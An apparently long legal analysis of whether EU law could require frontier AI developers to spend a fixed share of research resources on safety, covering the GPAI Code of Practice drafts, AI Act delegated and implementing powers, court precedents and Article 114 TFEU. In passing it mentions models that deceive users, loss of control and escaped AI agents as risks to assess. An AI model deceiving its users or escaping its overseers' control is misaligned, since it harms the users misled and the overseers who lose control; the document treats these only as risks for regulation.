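The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) removed both numbers, along with every other KPI. The drafters said they removed the 10% target because it was "vulnerable to specification gaming", an AI research term for satisfying the letter of a target while defeating its purpose. P could have met the target by renaming existing projects, or by moving people to exploratory work without giving them the chips to run experiments.

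The drafters gave a different reason for dropping the 75% target. Counting engineering hours seemed inappropriate for the size and structure of many providers, and it "would not be sufficient either", because they thought a company could put in the hours and still test its models badly.

Industry had also objected to measuring the commitment in engineering hours. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that a percentage of hours could lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating their tests. This is a good objection, because a company that found a way to do a week's testing in an hour would see its percentage fall. The objection has become stronger since AI agents took over much of the research.

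Still, it would be a stretch to say that lobbying made the drafters drop the 10% target. The complaint in the paper is about engineering hours, the unit of the 75% target, and exploratory research is not mentioned. The drafters also had 336 submissions to consider, and they deleted indicators that would have put almost no burden on companies, such as a target of two forms of background evidence per report. Both drafts included a drafting principle against unnecessary proxy metrics, and hours worked are a proxy for safety.

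In their published reasons, the drafters objected to how the 10% target would be measured, a problem that a tighter definition and an outside audit could at least partly solve. They did not say that the AI Act rules out a set share for safety research or that 10% would be too expensive.

The 10% target was removed from the Code before the research duty was. The third draft still required signatories to "advance the state of the art in systemic risk assessment and mitigation techniques", where necessary and as appropriate to their size and the risk. The final text of July 2025 has no such measure.

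| | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | Required, with a target of 10% of research hours | Required where necessary, no number | No separate duty; open-ended testing of models |
| Elicitation for the highest risks | Target of 75% of the hours on the largest non-safety project | State of the art, proportionate to the risk | At least the state of the art, matching likely misusers and expected uses |
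| Time for evaluations | "Enough time" | 20 business days as a possible sign of enough time | 20 business days as an example of appropriate time |

The final text has no notes on changes, so the reason for the second deletion has to be inferred. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another industry paper from the lobby register, no longer complains about percentages but asks for a shorter and simpler text, arguing that unnecessary provisions use up "finite risk management resources". The drafters did cut the commitments for the most capable models from 16 to 10, and they may have dropped the research measure in the process.

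This history gives mixed support to the argument that Article 55 already requires research. In March 2025 the experts evidently believed that a code based on Article 55 could include a duty to improve safety methods, but by July they had settled for encouraging such improvement.

### Would alignment research have counted?

Most proposals for a safety share centre on alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people intend. KPI 10.7.1 probably covered only part of this research.

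The words "exploratory safety research" are broad enough to include it, but they appeared in a narrower context. The KPI belonged to Measure 10.7, part of a commitment on collecting evidence about risks. The measure concerned exploratory work on the company's own most capable models, such as open-ended red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave without following a fixed list of tests. Its stated purpose was to assess risks from emerging capabilities, tendencies and effects. A separate commitment, with no research target, covered methods of reducing those risks.

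On this reading, a study of whether P's model deceives its users would count, because deception is a tendency that P must assess, but work on training the next model not to deceive would not count. Interpretability research would count if P used it to discover a danger, but not if P used it to remove one. Routine tests for known dangers would probably not count, since the KPI was for *exploratory* work and other measures covered standard evaluations.

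These distinctions would have decided whether P met the target. P puts 12% of its staff spending into safety and has 240 safety researchers among its 2,000. If all of them count, P is above 10%. If half work on mitigation or routine testing, the share is 6%, and P has to move another 80 people into work that counts, at a cost of 40 million euros a year.

The third draft widened the definition to exploratory research on "systemic risk assessment and mitigation", which would cover much more alignment work. But its examples were still mostly about assessment: better evaluation methods, research on the quality of evaluations, and support for forecasting. By then the drafters had dropped the percentage, so they never combined a broad definition with a number. The 10% target is therefore a precedent for something considerably smaller than a general safety share.

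### What the final Code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", and they include staff, money, access to information, and computing power. The chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory must provide all four and could not, for example, substitute spending on staff for computing power.

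Under Appendix 3.4, teams that evaluate models need adequate computing budgets, staff and engineering support, with enough capacity to run long tests, repeat them and check the results for software bugs. They also need enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators are also entitled to adequate resources.

Recitals (e) and (f) come closer to research in general. In (e), signatories recognise that assessing and mitigating systemic risk deserves "significant investment of time and resources". In (f), they recognise that the best methods are not yet settled and that the chapter should encourage providers to improve them. This wording lends some support to a safety share, but it expresses shared beliefs and imposes no separate duty.

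The chapter also makes automated AI research relevant to safety spending. When signatories identify a model's risks, they must consider its ability to do such research, which is a listed source of systemic risk. They must also always assess the risk of losing control, which according to the chapter can arise when models create or improve other models on their own. If P's next model can do most of P's research, the resources appropriate for its risks may increase even as P employs fewer human researchers. Under KPI 10.7.1, by contrast, fewer research hours would have meant fewer hours of safety research.

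The drafters dropped the KPIs in the third draft and made the reporting commitments more precise instead. Before releasing a model, a signatory now sends the AI Office a report that describes, among other things, the resources it gave to its evaluation teams. It must also keep a record of key decisions about risk, which the AI Office can request. The AI Office can therefore see whether a particular model's testers had enough chips. But the reports need not include R, the company's total research resources, so the AI Office cannot use them to work out what share of R goes to safety.

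### Can "appropriate" carry a number?

A regulator that wanted to derive a share from Measure 8.2 would start with the glossary, which defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This standard applies even though the measure contains no figure. If P's evaluators run out of computing power halfway through a test, P has not given them what they need.

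The 20 business days in Appendix 3.4 also show that the Code can attach a number to this word. That number became firmer while the others were dropped. In March 2025, 20 days "could" indicate enough time, and in July they became an example of what is appropriate. The number may have survived because it describes a specific task. A team either had 20 days to test the model or did not, whereas a figure of 10% of research hours does not show what anyone did with those hours.

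One can try to estimate a share from such tasks. The chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If P releases six models a year that need a full assessment, and a separate team spends 20 days on each risk for each model, the total is 4 × 6 × 20 = 480 team-days. At 220 working days a year, that is work for 2.2 teams. With ten people in a team, P needs 22 evaluators, or 1.1% of its researchers.

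Mitigation, security and monitoring would add to this, perhaps a great deal. Even so, the result is unlikely to be a stable percentage, because it depends on how many models P releases and how dangerous they are. If P doubled its research staff and released the same six models, the evaluators' share would fall to 0.55%, but their resources would be just as appropriate as before.

Industry practice could also provide a figure. Recital (a) says that appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. If most leading developers devoted 10% of their research computing to safety, the AI Office could ask P why 2% was enough. This is the most promising argument for a figure, but the comparison would only be evidence. P could reply that its models are less capable, or that it achieves the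 same protection with less computing. Recital (f) explicitly welcomes more efficient methods that achieve equal or better results.

A share of resources would also have to be based on what the resources are for, rather than who receives them. Under Measure 8.1, responsibility for a systemic risk can lie with the head of research or the head of product, who also run the business that creates the risk. Nearly all of P's computing budget could therefore go to someone "responsible for managing systemic risk", and a share based on recipients would be close to 100% and meaningless.

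EU courts have interpreted a similar word in data protection law, which requires companies and public bodies to take "appropriate" security measures. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a court must examine the specific measures in light of the risks. The body holding the data must prove that its measures were appropriate, but a successful attack does not by itself prove that they were inadequate. The case concerned binding law, but if the same approach applied to Measure 8.2, P would have to justify its allocation, and either 3% or 12% could pass or fail depending on the risks.

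The European Commission's guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets all of Commitment 8 according to its wording, context and purpose. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it works in practice. *Effet utile* supports a minimum level of resources, since responsibility without any would exist in name only. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and covers Measure 8.2 in less depth.

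As the text stands, "appropriate" can probably support a finding that a particular team had too few resources, but it cannot support a rule that every signatory must spend 10%, particularly since the drafters considered and removed such a figure.

### Who signed and what signing does

The Commission's list of August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 8.2, and so had to show in some other way that it complied with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the list.

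Commentators disagree about the legal effect of signing the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that compliance with the Code gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator assumes the company meets the law unless someone shows otherwise. *EU's AI Code of Practice* (Maiziere, 2025), a summary of the third draft for the British trade body techUK, also says that compliance could give this presumption. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) says it does not.

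The law firm's argument is stronger. Samwald and colleagues write in the chapter's objectives that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but grants a presumption of compliance only to those that follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications drawn up by European standards bodies at the Commission's request. P could therefore follow Measure 8.2 fully and still have to defend itself under Article 55.

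Signing the code still has practical advantages. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. In return, signatories accept a chapter that CSET considers far more demanding than industry practice at the time.

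The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the AI Act itself. Breaking a promise in the Code does not automatically breach the Act and is at most evidence of an infringement. The same would have applied to missing the 10% target if the Code had kept it.

### What companies publish about their resources

Signatories describe their risk management in a Safety and Security Framework. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, while the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The framework must describe who is responsible for what, but it need not list the resources those people receive. Published frameworks are therefore weak evidence of how well companies meet Measure 8.2.

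The company policies that predate the Code mostly deal with oversight. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 made a named officer responsible for carrying out the policy, including "the allocation of sufficient resources". This is close to Measure 8.2, although the Code places the duty of oversight on the company's management bodies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 divided oversight among an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and a committee of the board. Neither document set a share of resources for safety.

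In July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code (Daws, 2026). METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the Safety and Security chapter, with sections on resources for evaluation and how to allocate them. The framework is written for a hypothetical developer and some sections are placeholders, so it is a guide to what a company could disclose.

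The most informative figure, which comes from outside the Code, is Anthropic's rough estimate that safety takes 6% of its research compute. A company that can make a rough estimate can presumably make a better one for a regulator.

### How a share could return

The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. It has already started to gather relevant material. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the AI Office presented an overview of technological developments, including the automation of AI research, to an advisory forum on the Act.

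Experts would draft a new target and providers would comment on it, probably with the same objections as in 2025. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the Commission would then assess whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking the utmost account of the opinion of the member states' board. Each company would also have to agree, since under the preamble to the third draft, an update applies to signatories only once they sign it. Whether the Commission could make a code binding on everyone by implementing act is a separate question.

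Restoring KPI 10.7.1 unchanged would be the worst option, because companies could game it again, and staff hours are now a less meaningful measure than they were. A reporting duty would be much easier to defend. Signatories could disclose S and R in staff, money and computing power, using a common definition, with no minimum. This would fill the gap in the present reports and, after a year or two, show what the leading companies spend.

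A safe harbour would go further. Measure 8.1 already contains one, under which a company that assigns responsibilities in a specified way counts as having fulfilled the measure. The drafters could add a similar sentence to Measure 8.2, so that a company that devotes, say, 10% of its research compute to safety counts as having allocated appropriate resources. P could then either devote 10% or explain why less was enough. This would also answer part of the legal objection, because the test would still be whether resources are appropriate to the risk. However, it would create a new danger if a company with an exceptionally dangerous model could devote 10% and claim to have met its obligation.

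The AI Office might also try to avoid a new round of signatures by issuing guidance. Signatories have already recognised, in recital (i), that the chapter is to be interpreted in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. Guidance could explain how to judge whether computing resources are adequate and perhaps give examples. A general 10% minimum would be hard to present as an interpretation of "adequate", a word the drafters did not quantify, and providers could say they never agreed to it.

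### What a provider could do by not signing

A provider that disliked the new target could refuse the update. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, and Article 55(2) requires those that do not follow a code to show "alternative adequate means" of complying. The provider would have to explain how it controls the risks of its models, but it would not have to meet the 10% research target.

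In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that companies that do not sign the Code compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and it warned that they might receive more requests for information. A safety share in the Code would therefore still have some influence on P, which would have to explain why 3% was enough when its competitors had promised 10%, though a good explanation would suffice.

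The cost to developers limits how large a voluntary share can be. The old target, on its narrow reading, would have cost P 40 million euros a year in redirected staff time, and P might well accept that for an easier relationship with its regulator. A 10% floor on all research spending would redirect 700 million euros, more than the highest fine P could face. P might still agree if its main competitors did too, because then none of them would lose ground to the others. If one leading developer refused, that reason would be weaker for the rest.

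A company that rejects the research target might also reject the rest of the safety chapter, which includes deadlines for reporting incidents, a minimum time for evaluations and access for outside testers. xAI showed that companies can treat the chapters separately when it signed only one. The drafters of the next version would have to weigh the research target against the risk of losing a signatory's agreement to these other commitments.

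## Whether delegated or implementing acts could impose a share

Providers can refuse to sign the Code, so imposing a share on every large developer would require a binding act. Without a new law, the Commission could adopt such an act only under a power the AI Act already gives it. Either Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act. An implementing act may not add to the law, and it faces a weaker check. Under the procedure relevant here, a committee of member-state representatives can block it by a qualified majority, but Parliament has no veto. Because the two types of act differ in scope and oversight, the Commission cannot choose freely between them.

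### The delegated powers over general-purpose models

Four provisions in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models let the Commission adopt delegated acts.

| Provision | What the Commission may do | What this decides for a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | Change the thresholds for high-impact capabilities, such as 10^25 operations, and add benchmarks and indicators | Whether Article 55 applies to its model |
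| Article 52(4) | Specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model as posing systemic risk | Whether Article 55 applies to its model |
| Article 53(5) | Lay down methods for calculating figures in a model's technical documentation, especially training compute and energy use | How it calculates what it documents |
| Article 53(6) | Amend Annexes XI and XII, which list what a provider must document for regulators and for companies that build on its model | What it documents |

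The Commission can use these powers to expand or reduce the set of models covered by Article 55, but not to add to the duties in that article. Article 97 lists every provision under which it may adopt delegated acts, and Article 55 is not among them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's amending regulation of July 2026, rewrote that list but kept all four powers. The powers run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also revoke them at any time, or veto an individual act within three months, extendable to six.

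The Omnibus added two delegated powers, both outside this chapter. One, in Article 2(13), lets the Commission limit specified obligations for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, if another EU product law protects people at least as well. This power can only reduce duties. Parliament and the Council named the articles concerned, set the conditions and gave a deadline of August 2027. They gave the Commission no comparable power over Article 55.

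The Commission might try to use its existing powers indirectly, for instance by making a low safety share a criterion for designating a model under Annex XIII. But the existing criteria concern a model's capabilities and reach, and the change would give Provider P no reason to spend more on safety, because its largest model already exceeds the computing threshold.

Documentation is a more promising route. Annex XI already requires developers to document the compute used to train a model and, if the model poses systemic risk, to describe adversarial testing and alignment work. The Commission could plausibly add the compute used for this work and prescribe how to count it. P would then have to document part of S, its spending on safety research, but not R, its total research resources, because the annex covers individual models. P could object that Article 53(6) allows changes only in light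 of technological developments. The Commission's best answer would be to cite the automation of AI research as such a development.

A documentation duty would also be easier to enforce than Article 55, because the Commission can order compliance with Article 53 without first finding a serious risk.

### What only Parliament and the Council can decide

If the share is an essential element, a delegated act could not impose it, however broadly the delegation is worded, because Article 290 TFEU reserves essential elements for the legislature. The leading case, *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012), concerned sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The EU's border code allowed the Council to adopt additional surveillance rules. The Council used this power to let border guards stop ships, seize them and take the people on board to another country.

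The Court of Justice annulled the rules but kept them in force until new ones replaced them. Its reasons were that powers of this kind required political choices between conflicting interests, and that they could interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. The Court also treated a part of the rules labelled as guidelines as binding, because of their role in the plan for each operation. The AI Office would face a similar objection if it published a 10% "guideline" and then treated it as a minimum.

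In *Czech Republic v Commission* (C-696/15 P, 2017), the Court repeated both tests but found for the Commission. Two delegated regulations on information for drivers required each member state to appoint a body to check compliance. The Czech government argued that the underlying directive did not authorise this. The Court accepted the requirement as a way of making the directive's rules work. A delegated act can therefore create new obligations, provided they stay within the delegation and leave the main political choices to the legislature.

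A 10% share would probably fail both tests. Setting the figure means weighing protection from catastrophic risks against slower progress and companies' reduced control over their own money. Proposals so far range from about 5% of compute to a third of research budgets, and nobody has a technical method for choosing between them. On fundamental rights, a 10% floor on all research spending would determine how P uses 700 million euros a year.

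The Commission's best counterargument is that it can already decide whether a company has any duties under Article 55, because it can move the threshold of 10^25 operations under Article 51(3). However, Parliament and the Council chose those duties themselves and specified that the threshold is meant to identify the most capable models. The Commission only keeps the number up to date. The Act contains no earlier choice about a safety share that the Commission could update, and Article 2(8) even weighs against one, since it exempts research before a model's release. No EU court has applied the essential-element rule to a company's research budget, but the Commission would be unlikely to win.

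### Approval of a code

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". This power looked useful for imposing a share because the Commission could have approved a code that contained a 10% target.

Approval would still not have made the code compulsory. The EU's data protection law also uses the phrase "general validity" for codes of conduct, which companies remain free to join or ignore. The phrase means that a company can rely on the code throughout the EU. Several member states, by contrast, extend collective wage agreements to every employer in an industry, including those that never signed. Article 55(2) of the AI Act would also have let providers continue to comply by other adequate means.

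The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act. Under its recital 41, such approval is unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This almost settles commentators' disagreement on that point in favour of Mishcon de Reya. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Some official guides, such as the Portuguese government page *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, still list the old power.

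### Common rules in place of an inadequate code

Under paragraph 9 of *Article 56*, which the Omnibus did not change, the Commission may adopt "common rules for the implementation" of Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Such rules would bind providers that refused to sign the Code, so this is the most serious candidate among the implementing powers for imposing a share.

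The power is currently unavailable because the Code was published in July 2025 and the Commission judged it adequate the following month. The Commission must keep reviewing the Code and could change its mind, but the lack of a safety share would be a poor reason to do so. Adequacy depends on whether the Code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. If those articles do not require a share, the Code does not need one to be adequate. A finding of inadequacy would also prevent Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the other signatories from relying on the Code to show that they comply.

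If the Commission found the Code inadequate for some other reason, such as weak rules on containing AI agents, it would have to decide how far common rules could go. The line between clarifying a law and supplementing it comes from *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014), which concerned EURES, a network of European employment services. An EU regulation required these services to exchange information about vacancies and applicants. The Commission reorganised the network by implementing decision, and Parliament argued that this supplemented the regulation and so required a delegated act.

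The Court upheld the decision. An implementing act may add detail if it

- pursues the general aims of the law, and
- is necessary or appropriate for implementing the law, without supplementing or amending it, even in its non-essential parts.

The judgment leaves the Commission considerable discretion, because the court accepted detailed rules on who took part in the network and how it was run. All these rules served to carry out a task the regulation had already set.

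The test gives different answers for different rules about resources under Article 55. A minimum of 20 working days for testing a dangerous capability would probably count as clarification, since the Act already requires state-of-the-art evaluation and a hurried test may not meet that standard. The same is true of a rule that evaluators must have enough computing power to finish their tests. A duty to investigate unexplained dangerous behaviour before release is less certain to qualify, but it still concerns the risks of a particular model.

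By contrast, a 10% floor on all research spending would create a separate obligation instead of describing how to meet an existing one, because it would depend on P's budget and not on the risks of P's models.

Article 56(9) refers to the issues in paragraph 2, which include measures for assessing and managing systemic risk. Those measures must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and likelihood, and a flat percentage meets neither requirement. The Commission could point out that Article 56(4) expressly mentions key performance indicators, and that a draft of the Code had a 10% indicator, but paragraph 4 is about what codes should contain, and paragraph 9 does not refer to it.

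### Standards and common specifications

The Commission can also ask European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards. Under Article 40, a provider that follows such a standard has a presumption of conformity once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof but does not create a duty to spend a given share. If a standard included a 10% share and P met it, the AI Office would presume that P complied with the obligations the standard covers. P would still have to secure its data centres if the standard did not cover security. If P ignored the standard, it would have to show other adequate means of complying with Article 55, and it could do so with a share of 3%.

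In practice, standards can be hard to avoid. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a case about public access to standards for toys, the Court of Justice acknowledged that proving compliance in other ways can involve so much extra cost and administration that companies have little real choice. A standard that included a share would put pressure on smaller developers in particular. It would affect P less, because P could save up to 700 million euros a year by paying for a good case that it complies by other means.

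Standards bodies would probably not choose a percentage anyway. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires the organisation to determine and provide the resources it needs but, like Measure 8.2 of the Code, sets no figure.

Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself by implementing act if it has requested a standard and the request has failed, for example because no standards body accepted it or the result was unsatisfactory. Common specifications can cover the obligations of general-purpose model providers, including those in Article 55. The Omnibus also left Article 41 unchanged. Its only addition to Article 40 concerns joint standards for high-risk systems and other regulated products.

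Article 41 is somewhat stricter than Article 40, because a provider that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. P could still argue that its models were just as safe with less spending. The Act also defines common specifications as technical specifications that provide a means of complying with its requirements. A method for testing whether a model deceives its users fits that definition far better than a rule about the company's budget.

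### The supervisory fee judgments

So far the problem has been the lack of a power to create the obligation. Two judgments from September 2025 show that the Commission can also lose in court when the obligation is valid, if it sets the calculation method in the wrong type of act.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, makes very large platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. The fee must be proportionate to each service's average number of monthly users in the EU. When it drew up the detailed rules, the European Commission (2023) explained that a provider never pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income. A company with a profit of 2 billion euros would pay at most 1 million euros.

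The Commission divides its estimated costs for the coming year among the services, then adjusts each amount for the service's number of users and the number of days it came under the special rules. Leaving aside the cap and the days, suppose the costs are 40 million euros and there are two services, with 100 million and 300 million users. They pay 10 million and 30 million euros. If a different way of counting gives the second service only 200 million users, its fee falls to 26.7 million and the other's rises to 13.3 million, so each company has an interest in how the Commission counts everyone's users.

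In March 2023 the Commission adopted a delegated regulation that set out the formula. The regulation only named possible sources for the number of users: figures from the providers, answers to requests for information, or any other information available to the Commission. That autumn the Commission found the providers' figures hard to compare. It worked out a common method using data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and attached it to the implementing decision it sent to each provider. Meta and TikTok challenged the decisions sent to them.

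In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could use a common method for counting users and had good reasons to do so, but held that it was wrong to put the method in an implementing decision. The Digital Services Act requires a delegated act to contain the detailed methodology for the fee, and calculating the fee requires counting users. The delegated regulation contained no more detail on the count than the Act itself.

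The Commission argued that the annex merely explained its reasoning, but the judges replied that a long, general document applying to every provider was a methodology. The judges also rejected its argument that a detailed delegated act would need updating every year, because the law itself gave changes in technology and markets as a reason for using delegated acts. The Commission also cited business secrets, but the common method contained none. Attaching the method to individual decisions had let the Commission avoid the scrutiny that delegated acts receive, including a possible veto by Parliament or the Council.

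The judges called the user count an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, meaning that it was too important to leave out of the delegated act. They were not referring to an essential element in the sense of Article 290 TFEU, which the Commission could not have adopted even by delegated act.

Meta won on the same ground, according to *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on both cases from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Neither company got an immediate refund. The General Court kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, because the duty to pay was sound and refunding the money at once could have left the Commission without funds for supervision. In the meantime, the Commission could put the method into a new delegated act or, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, add it to the existing one.

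The Commission played down its defeat, saying it needed only a "formal correction", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), but it still appealed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* dates the appeal in Meta's case to 20 November 2025, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists both appeals as pending at the end of March 2026. The 12 months had therefore not begun. Amazon, Google, Meta, Stripchat, TikTok and Zalando had brought nine further cases about later fees, which were also pending. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), companies object to the use of group-wide profits as well as to the user figures.

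The sums in dispute are small compared with a safety share. All the fees charged in 2025 came to 54.8 million euros, and a 10% floor would redirect nearly 13 times as much within P alone. If platforms go to court over how the Commission counts users, AI developers would do the same over how it counts safety research.

For a safety share, the method for calculating S and R corresponds to the user count. Suppose a law set a required share of 10% and required the Commission to set out the detailed calculation in a delegated act. If the Commission instead attached its definition of research to the decision it sent each provider, P could have its decision annulled on the General Court's reasoning. The Commission could avoid annulment more easily if it won on appeal, but winning would not help it impose a share under the present AI Act, which contains none.

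### What a new law could leave to the Commission

Parliament and the Council would have to decide the main features of a share themselves but could delegate some of the detail. They could hardly delegate the choice of unit, since it determines whether a 10% floor costs P nothing or 720 million euros a year. Delegating the percentage would raise the same difficulty. If the law let the Commission choose any figure between 5% and 15% of total research spending, the Commission would decide whether P had to redirect 200 million or 1.2 billion euros a year.

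A list of qualifying activities is easier to delegate, provided that the law itself defines safety research. Suppose routine tests make up a third of P's safety spending and the Commission decides that they do not count. S falls from 300 to 200 million euros, and the amount P must redirect rises from 700 to 800 million. The extra 100 million is a lot of money, but the Commission would be applying a definition that Parliament and the Council had chosen. Rules on audits, reporting dates and the price a company charges itself for its own chips would also be suitable for delegation.

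The legislature has some freedom to choose between delegated and implementing acts. In a 2014 case about fees for approving biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, the Commission argued that the law should have given it a delegated power instead of an implementing one. The Court of Justice rejected the challenge and held that it would intervene only if the legislature had made a manifest error. A law on safety shares could therefore leave audit forms to implementing acts and the list of qualifying research to delegated acts, with little risk that a court would object.

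The Commission would then have to choose a measurement that serves the purpose of the law. It failed to do so with energy labels for vacuum cleaners. The law required the labels to show buyers how much energy the machines consumed during use, but the Commission's delegated regulation had the machines tested with empty dust containers. After the manufacturer Dyson sued, the Court of Justice treated information about actual use as an essential element of the law, and the General Court annulled the regulation in 2018. A delegated act that counted safety researchers without considering whether they had any chips to work with would be open to a similar challenge.

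## Whether the Treaties allow a new law, and its reach outside the EU

Parliament and the Council can delegate the details of a safety share only if the Treaties let them adopt one. Suppose they add an Article 55a to the AI Act that requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to devote at least 10% of its research resources to safety. They would probably rely on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market, where goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. Article 114 is the main legal basis of the AI Act, and the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft of the Digital Omnibus, also cites it. A law under Article 114 needs a majority in Parliament and the votes of 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population, so no single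 government can veto it.

Article 114 TFEU mentions neither AI nor research. Marušić (2025), in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, describes it as a functional power, one that covers any subject with a sufficient link to the internal market. That flexibility has led to complaints of "competence creep", the gradual growth of EU power beyond what the member states agreed to.

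### What the Court requires of an internal-market law

The Court of Justice set limits to the power in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually called *Tobacco Advertising I*. A 1998 directive had banned almost all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products. Germany objected that this was a health measure, and the Treaty ruled out harmonising national health laws. The Court annulled the directive because Article 114, which then had a different number, is not a general power to regulate the market. Its reasoning gives a test with three steps:

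1. The law must genuinely aim to improve the internal market.
2. National laws must differ in a way that obstructs free movement or appreciably distorts competition, or such obstacles must be likely to arise.
3. The law must actually help to remove or prevent them.

The EU could lawfully have banned tobacco advertisements in newspapers, because newspapers cross borders and member states were tightening their advertising rules, which made obstacles to trade in newspapers probable. But banning advertisements on parasols and ashtrays did not help trade in those products. The directive also let member states impose stricter rules and did not guarantee that products which complied with it could circulate freely.

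The Court did not object to the health motive as such. If the conditions of Article 114 are met, protecting the public can be a decisive reason for the choices in the law. The aim of preventing catastrophic harm would therefore not disqualify Article 55a.

On competition, the Court distinguished remote advantages, such as those of advertising agencies in lenient countries, from differences in production costs, such as those caused by national rules on waste from making the white pigment titanium dioxide. A safety share would clearly fall into the second category. If France required developers under its jurisdiction to spend 10% of their research budgets on safety and Germany required nothing, a company like Provider P would have to redirect 700 million euros a year under French law. The EU could harmonise such rules without much legal difficulty, but at present neither country requires a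 share.

### No national share to harmonise

No member state appears to be planning a safety share. Italy's national AI law, passed in 2025, does not regulate how developers divide their research budgets. The American proposals do not support using Article 114, which concerns differences between the laws of member states. Under *Tobacco Advertising I*, the mere possibility that a member state will adopt a share is not enough to justify an EU law under that article.

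An opponent could also cite the Court's 2006 judgment on the European Cooperative Society, a type of company created by EU law. The Court held that the regulation creating this type of company did not harmonise national laws on cooperatives, because it left them unchanged, and that the EU therefore needed a different legal basis. Article 55a would likewise create an EU obligation without replacing any national one.

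The best precedent for acting early is *Vodafone* (C-58/08), which concerned EU caps on the retail charges for using a mobile phone abroad and the wholesale charges that networks paid each other. According to Solicitors Journal's *Keep on roaming*, the operators that challenged the caps argued that the regulation was not really a single-market measure. The Court found it enough that member states were likely to adopt differing measures. As its press release, *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), explains, prices had stayed high for years, attempts to lower them under existing law had failed, and member states were under pressure to act.

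That objection would be stronger against a safety share. In *Vodafone*, authorities and consumer groups across the EU had complained about the prices that the regulation capped. The security incidents of summer 2026 may also put governments under pressure, but governments worried about escaped AI agents are more likely to ask for better containment than for a percentage of research spending.

However, *Vodafone* also shows that an EU law need not copy the national measures it prevents. The Court expected member states to cap only retail prices, yet it allowed the EU to cap wholesale prices as well. The EU might similarly justify a share by showing that governments were likely to restrict dangerous models in different ways. National restrictions on a popular AI product are plausible, since Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. But the argument is weak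 at the third step of the test, because P could spend 10% on safety research and still release a model that Italy wanted to block. The share would therefore help only a little, and only indirectly, to keep P's models moving freely.

The recitals of the new law would be fairly easy to write. Marušić notes that under a 2015 judgment on seal products, a law's preamble need only describe the general situation that led to it and need not name the member states whose rules caused the problem. Recital 3 of the AI Act refers only to "certain Member States" that had explored national rules. But the Court will still check whether the stated aim is real, and a recital about likely national safety shares would need some evidence.

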